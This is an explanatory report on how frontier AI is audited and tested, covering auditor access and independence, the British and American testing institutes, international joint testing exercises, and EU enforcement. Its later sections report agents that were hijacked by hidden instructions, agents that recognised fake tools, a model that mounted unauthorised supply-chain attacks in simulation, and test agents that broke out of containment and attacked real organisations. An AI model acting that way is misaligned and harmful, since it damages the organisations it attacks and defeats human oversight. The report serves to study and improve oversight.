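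Larkmoor then arranges access by screening the auditor's staff, giving them monitored laptops or a secure room, and opening accounts that expire on a fixed date. Meanwhile, the auditor writes the test plan, including the threshold for passing. Registering the plan before anyone sees results makes it harder for either side to change the threshold afterwards.

The auditor then gathers evidence by running private tests, reading the incident log and interviewing key staff. She should also confirm that the version she tests is the one customers will get. Larkmoor must not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train Wren to pass them.

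The auditor drafts her findings, and Larkmoor can then correct factual errors. Its objections go on the record, and an arbitrator settles any dispute that would hold up the report. The board receives the full version, and the public gets a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

The table shows how much time preparation might save if each step begins when the previous one ends. The durations are invented.

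| Step | Days without preparation | Days with preparation | What can be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and contract | 30 | 2 | A standard contract with blanks for the version and the claims |
| Secure access | 14 | 1 | Screened staff, a secure room, a tested way to open accounts |
| Test plan | 14 | 3 | Agreed criteria and private test sets |
| Evidence | 21 | 21 | Very little, because the new version does not exist yet |
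| Analysis and draft | 10 | 8 | A report template |
| Company's corrections | 7 | 5 | A fixed deadline and a named arbitrator |
| Redaction and publication | 7 | 2 | Rules on what counts as confidential |
| **Total** | **103** | **42** | |

Most of the time is saved before the auditor starts testing. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.9 during the slow audit and 1.3 during the fast one. To keep that growth below 25%, an audit would have to finish within 35 days, and even the fast audit takes longer. To speed it up further, the auditor would have to shorten the evidence stage by checking less or hiring more people.

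### Letting auditors in safely

Access is slow to arrange partly because developers have good reasons to worry about it. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its trained parameters, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, government and the security industry.

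The study rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk, such as theft of the model or a stolen password. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Asking the model questions is among the safest, but a rival could still use the answers to train an imitation. The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors expect to revise as evidence comes in.

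For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual protections. The technical ones include secure computing environments from which nobody can export data, and passwords that expire automatically. The procedural ones include session logs, security training and a checklist for closing accounts. Contracts can require the auditor to destroy data after the audit, or to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours.

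Both sides can agree on most of this long before an audit begins, but accounts should not stay open between audits. Open accounts are convenient for the auditor, but a thief could use them too, so it is better to rehearse opening them quickly.

In the study's list, the developer alone is responsible for every technical protection, while the two sides share nearly all the others. A reluctant developer can therefore delay easily. Larkmoor could agree to an audit in principle and then spend three months building the secure environment. Requiring developers to keep such an environment ready would prevent this, but the accord's published commitments do not include that requirement.

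Researchers also define levels of access differently. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with "black-box" access can read the model's written reasoning. Hurel and colleagues class the raw reasoning as "grey-box", a deeper level of access. If a contract promised black-box access, the two sides could therefore disagree about whether the auditor may read the reasoning, which is one of the most useful kinds of evidence.

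Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for such access and did not try to define how much is sufficient. Google, which would have to grant its own auditors such access, supported the project. The study is more useful for making access safe than for deciding how much an auditor should have.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Financial auditing has long worked much the same way, and its scandals show the danger. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A company that expects a harsh report can look for a more lenient firm, or keep the weakest part of its business out of the audit's scope.

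Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the commitment with audits of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

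Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and some of her remedies would suit its business. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of audit quality, with accreditation "where appropriate". A rule that favoured accredited firms would help Schellman compete with a nonprofit such as METR, which may know much more about how models behave. She accepts that auditing experience alone does not qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system. The gap she describes is real despite her commercial interest, and Brundage and colleagues had called for rules on most of the same points months before the accord.

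Under her remedies, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want to go further. They think a fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for hiring them. One possible design is a levy on all frontier developers, with an independent board that spends the money and assigns an auditor to each company. The board could reappoint a harsh auditor even if the company objected.

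Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. The frontier AI industry is almost too small for such limits. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same, would get 16.7% of its income from each and exceed both limits. To stay within 10%, a firm that sold one level 2 audit for $1 million would need at least $9 million of other business. Large accounting firms could easily manage that, but specialist AI evaluators might not, so a strict limit could exclude some of the people best able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

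Experts' own finances cause a similar problem, because many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so the proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period.

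Auditors also need oversight. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. A similar body for AI could certify auditors, re-examine their work and withdraw their credentials, but it would probably need legislation. Until then, the audit report may be the most practical safeguard. If Larkmoor refuses to show its incident log without a good reason, the auditor should record the refusal and draw an unfavourable conclusion from it. Readers would then know that the log was withheld, and Larkmoor would gain less by withholding it.

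### Amodei's case for a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but wants binding rules as well. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for compulsory testing and auditing, like that required for cars, aircraft and drugs, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Anthropic published a corresponding framework. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

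In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added a proposal for embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would give an outside team continuing access, like the access Anthropic has begun to give METR. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the access permanent, but it rests on a voluntary commitment that Anthropic could drop.

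Embedded evaluators could save a lot of time because they might hear of an incident on the day it happened and would already have their accounts and passes. But people who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, though it would mean training newcomers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

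A wait of this length would give auditors a realistic deadline. The prepared audit of Wren, at 42 days, would fit comfortably, but the unprepared one, at 103 days, and most level 2 audits would not. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which leaves time for roughly one METR evaluation. These waits apply only to the use of a model in AI research, so they would not by themselves keep an unaudited model from reaching customers.

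A law would also need enough competent auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a governance plan from OpenAI and concluded that most of what the plan needed to work did not exist yet, including methods of measurement and institutions to carry out assessments. Amodei's law would face the same shortage. If every developer had to hire an auditor before enough good ones existed, many would end up hiring bad ones.

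Critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting AI regulation, as Amodei acknowledged in September. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable in general, because a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. But a $600,000 level 1 audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, so it would deter few serious competitors as long as the law covered only frontier developers. The criticism would be stronger if the law also covered smaller developers, or if the largest companies wrote the audit standards.

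Amodei's other positions also make capture a less convincing explanation. A company that wanted a law to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability for harm. In passages of the plan quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei instead says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but complains more broadly that Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "still woefully inadequate".

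### When rivals agree to be careful

US competition law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to produce less or delay products. An agreement to slow AI development could look like one of these, whatever its motive. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

That support could be a formal exemption from competition law, or guidance from regulators on which kinds of cooperation they would accept. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it would protect the companies less because US law also lets private plaintiffs sue over illegal agreements.

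The accord's legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Larkmoor can hire an auditor without anyone else's agreement, so that step carries little legal risk. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Many industries write joint technical standards lawfully, but the meetings would become risky if the companies began to discuss release dates or prices. Sharing an auditor is also risky because the auditor could pass one company's plans to another. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean team" used in company mergers, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

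A private agreement among the six companies to wait 60 days before using each new model in research would be much harder to defend under antitrust law than a shared audit standard. If Congress imposed the same wait on every frontier developer, the companies would not need an agreement, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

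## Government testing institutes and their joint exercises

Unlike the auditors in the White House accord, a government testing institute does not work for the companies it checks, so it can publish a harsh result without losing a client. But in Britain and the United States, an institute still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release.

### The British and American institutes

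Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release. According to the UK government, the institute also tests models after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, as MeriTalk reports, later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more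 than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased models. The announcement does not list the models or results.

CAISI is small and has become less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress began to question in August. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its published work appeared under the old name.

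### Can an institute delay a release?

Neither institute has the legal power to delay a release. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

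Thirty days is long enough for a METR evaluation but not for the audit of Wren, which took 42 days even with advance preparation. The government's tests also cover only hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though it accepts that this would take more time and money.

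Outsiders have little other information about the tests. When the administration finalised them in August, an official gave no details of the metrics or of how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

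The White House can still slow a release by asking the company. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, whatever the order says about licensing.

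Such requests can also keep a model from a foreign institute. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official explained that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reportedly dropped the request within about three weeks (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

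eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that the British government had not announced compulsory testing of AI models before release. Even if it did, a British law might only let ministers keep an untested model off the British market. It would be hard to enforce against a company that released the model elsewhere first.

### Testing with the developer's help

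When a developer cooperates, an institute can test a model before the public gets it and can use a version without the usual filters, neither of which an outsider with a customer account can do. The British and American institutes, for example, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic deployed it, and published their evaluation in November 2024. If such a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before anyone misuses it.

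In one cyber evaluation, the British institute gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. This measured the most the models could do, but eWeek pointed out that it limits how far the results apply to ordinary customers. If Wren broke into a simulated bank under these conditions, the test would show that Larkmoor depends on its filters, but only a test with the filters on would show whether they work.

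The institutes also test what models do without being asked. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulations that gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the chance to mount a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Astra did so without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding concerns Astra's tendencies as well as its skill, and the developer could use it to change the model's training, but the institute cannot order the developer to do so.

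### Testing DeepSeek without its help

The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so a tester can run them on computers that DeepSeek does not control. DeepSeek then cannot see the test questions, change the model or withdraw access. The tester does not have to negotiate a contract and can take as long as the work requires.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. The DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack as agents, by feeding them malicious instructions, and to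 jailbreak, by prompting them to ignore their safeguards. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

This kind of evaluation can examine a model in depth, but not the company that developed it. CAISI could not inspect DeepSeek's training records, incident log or unreleased models. A downloaded model may also behave differently from DeepSeek's own app, where the company can add filters.

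CAISI's findings came with a political message. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gives other governments a reason to check them. Checking is easier than it would be for a closed model, because anyone can download the same version and repeat the public tests.

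Private tests are harder to repeat, but they can reveal more. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Developers could not have trained on two of the nine benchmarks, including PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built. The table compares PortBench with a public software engineering test.

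| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. PortBench may simply be harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones, since GPT-5.4 mini fell by 32 points between the two tests and DeepSeek by 30. The wider gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. Either way, a government that looked only at the public test would have greatly underestimated the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5.

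Even CAISI's reports are not always comparable. In a later evaluation, CAISI (2025) used a larger set of questions about censorship and warned readers not to compare the scores with those in the first DeepSeek report. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combined CAISI's own test results with those reported by Z.ai, and the two deserve different weight.

CAISI can warn people about an open-weight model but cannot recall it. By the time of the first report, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

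### Ten members and a new name

The two institutes also work together in a network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change, which removed "safety" from the name, as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The members' aims differ. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that promote innovation,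 "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

As coordinator, Britain leads the writing of shared guidance. It has no authority over the other institutes, and they do not have to adopt what the Network recommends.

The members have also tested models together, first in November 2024 and again in February 2025, and learned that small changes in method could greatly alter the results. The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), used one AI model as a judge and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker in other languages than in English. For the third exercise, the members used two AI judges and kept their verdicts off the main sheet where people recorded their own, so that people would not simply agree with the AI.

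### The third exercise: fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Nine members took part. The United States did not, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, is dated 17 July 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

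Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The test had three kinds of task:

1. A user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
2. A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
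3. A user asks for something harmless but risky, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do.

The members prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do real damage. Singapore ran two agents, a larger closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B). Two other models, C and D, judged the transcripts, and people from the participating institutes then annotated the transcripts in their own languages.

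Model A passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. These are overall results for four of the nine languages:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

Most of these differences between languages are small enough to be due to chance. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction, and Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. The gap between the two models is much larger, and Model A did better in every language. Model A's English score is also uncertain. The French team reports it as 60% and doesn't explain why this differs from the 57% in the Canadian team's analysis.

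The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it mixes safety with skill. An agent fails if it refuses a harmless task or if it cannot use the tools. In Hindi, Model B passed 31% of the tasks with a malicious user but only 11% of those with a hidden instruction, a difference that is not visible in its overall score of 26%. The French team concluded that each kind of task needs its own score.

The Farsi results show how the mixture can mislead a regulator who sees only the score. Both models scored better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even when someone had planted a malicious instruction. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the models were less able to carry out malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful. It had seen many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and expects the models to become less safe in the language as they become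 more capable.

The AI judges were not good enough to replace people. Model C's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D's in 23% to 41%. Their errors were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries whose languages have less training data would have the most reason to distrust automated tests.

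Some agents also recognised that the tools were fake. One made up an identity for a social security application while describing the task as a simulation. The exercise recorded at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B.

### The third exercise: hacking

Britain led the second strand, on how much the set-up of a hacking test affects its result. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of exercises, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). In each task, an agent must find hidden text by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. The agents normally made ten attempts at each task. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

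| Change in the set-up | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, Model F's from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| More randomness in the model's choice of words (a "temperature" of 1.15 instead of 0.55) | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Instructions to reason in a more structured way | On Intercode, Model E fell to about 62% and Model F to between 51% and 56%; the statistical analysis found no significant effect overall |
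| Twice as much text allowed per attempt (5 million tokens, or word pieces, instead of 2.5 million) | Almost no extra successes |
| One of the main tools removed | A slight decline; the agents usually found a way around it |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. Two institutes using different benchmarks could therefore test the same model carefully, and one could report that it solves two-thirds of hacking tasks while the other reports that it solves one in ten.

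Single attempts were unreliable, too. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. An institute that counts a task as solved after any success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts. Counting any success is suited to estimating what a patient attacker could achieve, while averaging is suited to measuring how reliable the agent is. The British institute has since released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which should save time in a fast audit.

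Faults in the test may have mattered as much as the settings. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. On Intercode, a search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In the extreme case where all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, Model F's score would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, reversing their ranking. The true effect is probably smaller, because the search also caught faults that an agent could work around. Still, a government choosing between the two models should want someone to read the transcripts of the failed attempts first.

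The published summary contains an error that would have led a foreign official who read nothing else to adjust the wrong model. The detailed analysis found that Model E did worse with more randomness and that Model F hardly changed. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the short account on the British institute's website.

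### What the members agreed in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Several respond to problems like those in the joint exercises. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they design a test, and choose settings to match, depending on whether they want to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should read transcripts or otherwise check for faults, state how uncertain the results are, and explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, take account of different languages and cultures, and make their tests resemble real use.

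These standards are sensible, and the fraud strand would not have met some of them, because it ran each test once and reported average pass rates without margins of error.

The members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a model's ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- what to publish and what to keep secret
- how flexible a standard report should be
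- how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it

Members have since published answers to some of these questions. France's institute recommends starting with the decision that a test should inform, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as dangerous biological data or working jailbreaks. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that users encounter a model only through a product built on it, so evaluators should invest in testing the product as well.

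The Network finished its first full guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs and fixing faults. The guidance is for outside evaluators, who could include auditors hired by companies. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2026) says the guidance concerns tests that software scores without direct human judgement. This makes it useful for fast checks, but automated judges had proved unreliable on agents in the third exercise. The members plan to work on agents next.

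They have not published another joint exercise. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, still counted three.

### Could one country accept another's results?

If Singapore has already tested Wren, Kenya could save months by accepting the result, provided the test covered the same version of Wren with the same settings, and the risks that matter in Kenya. A test in English would provide little evidence about fraud in Kiswahili, where the automated judges were among the least reliable.

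Kenya would also have to trust the institute that did the work, because Kenya may not be able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated and annotated data, and helped to analyse the hacking results, but has no documented role in running a model. Its experience so far is in supplying and judging tests on systems that others control, though the researchers note that this does not prove Kenya was unable to run the tests.

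The third exercise offers some evidence that countries can check each other. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's English annotations, which takes much less work than repeating the tests. If Singapore had wrongly graded 16 of its 156 transcripts, a second institute that reread 30 of the 156 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one error. Rereading could catch careless or biased grading within days, but it would not reveal a badly designed task or a model that recognised the test.

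A more direct trial would have two institutes test the same model separately and compare their scores. The hacking strand came close, since three institutes used a common set-up. But its main results are broken down by model and setting rather than by institute, so they don't show how closely the British and Australian results agreed.

As with any audit, a bad result is easier to accept than a clean one. Kenya could check a warning about Wren by repeating the request in Singapore's transcript, but it would have to take a clean result largely on trust. That trust is harder to build because institutes are least willing to share the details of the tests that matter most, those on weapons and hacking.

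For now, members could reasonably act on each other's warnings at once, but accept a finding of no problems only with the transcripts and a local test in their own country's languages. The Network's published practices do not commit members to either.

### What the Network lacks as a monitoring body

The Network improves the methods a monitoring body would need, but it does not monitor anyone. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Members can share only the access they have, and the events of September 2026 showed that a request from one member's government could interrupt another member's access. The EU has legal powers over AI companies, but the Network cannot use them.

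The network has no standing inspectorate either. For each exercise, the institutes divide the work among their own staff, who then return to their national duties. This process is slow, and the members reported in June 2025 on their second exercise, which they had carried out in February. At the current pace, the time horizon of frontier models roughly doubles in those same four months or so.

The Network also cannot punish anyone for a bad result. The third exercise did not name the models it tested, which suited its purpose of comparing methods and may have made cooperation easier. But this meant that customers could not identify Model B and avoid it, and its developer faced no public pressure to improve it.

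China is not a member of the Network, so any exchange of testing methods between Washington and Beijing has to take place outside it. The Network's institutes can download and test Chinese open-weight models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, but the Network gives them no access to China's closed models, its developers' records or its government's test results. Chinese officials have no say in the Network's standards and little reason to accept findings from a group in which one member's stated aim is to counter authoritarian influence.

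## The EU AI Office and the test-agent breaches of 2026

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission can legally require an AI developer to answer questions and give it access to a model. It does this through its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Four months later, the Office had questioned both companies and was still assessing their replies.

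### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both cases as agents breaking out of test environments. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a news report from the end of July, identifies the OpenAI models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and says they spent about four days inside Hugging Face.

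The same report quotes a Commission official who told journalists on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Whether they did so quickly enough depends on when each company discovered its breach.

### Two sets of questions

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the breaches |
| 31 July | The Commission says it is in contact with both companies |
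| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, on general safety practices |
| 9 October | The Office's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October, after the meeting | OpenAI and Anthropic receive questions about the breaches |
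| 25 November | The Commission publishes an outline of those questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

News reports date the requests to either August or October because the Office sent two sets. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first set to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the timing that week in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

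The Commission's safety questions in August were general and covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions. She said some providers had not received them because the Commission had already been talking closely with those companies.

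The second set concerned the breaches. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, since the meeting of 9 October, the panel has contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on "recent loss-of-control incidents". The requests therefore cannot have been final before 9 October, and Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, also dates them to October.

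Some of the confusion probably comes from a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), published the same day, linked the requests to the breaches. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as listing security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use in the speech, which match the subjects of the August letters.

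In October, the AI Office asked each company about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any of these affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and security. Asking about every instance was sensible because it could reveal incidents the companies had not disclosed. Still, the Office has to rely on the companies' accounts unless it can check them against other evidence.

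### How soon a company must report

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, frontier models) to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

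| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

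Two American states have their own reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

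In the earlier example, Wren broke into another firm's server on 1 March and the firm traced the intrusion on 20 March. If the firm told Larkmoor the same day, Larkmoor would have to report by 23 March under New York's limit, by 25 March under the EU code and by 4 April under California's limit. None of these limits would shorten the 19 days before anyone noticed the intrusion.

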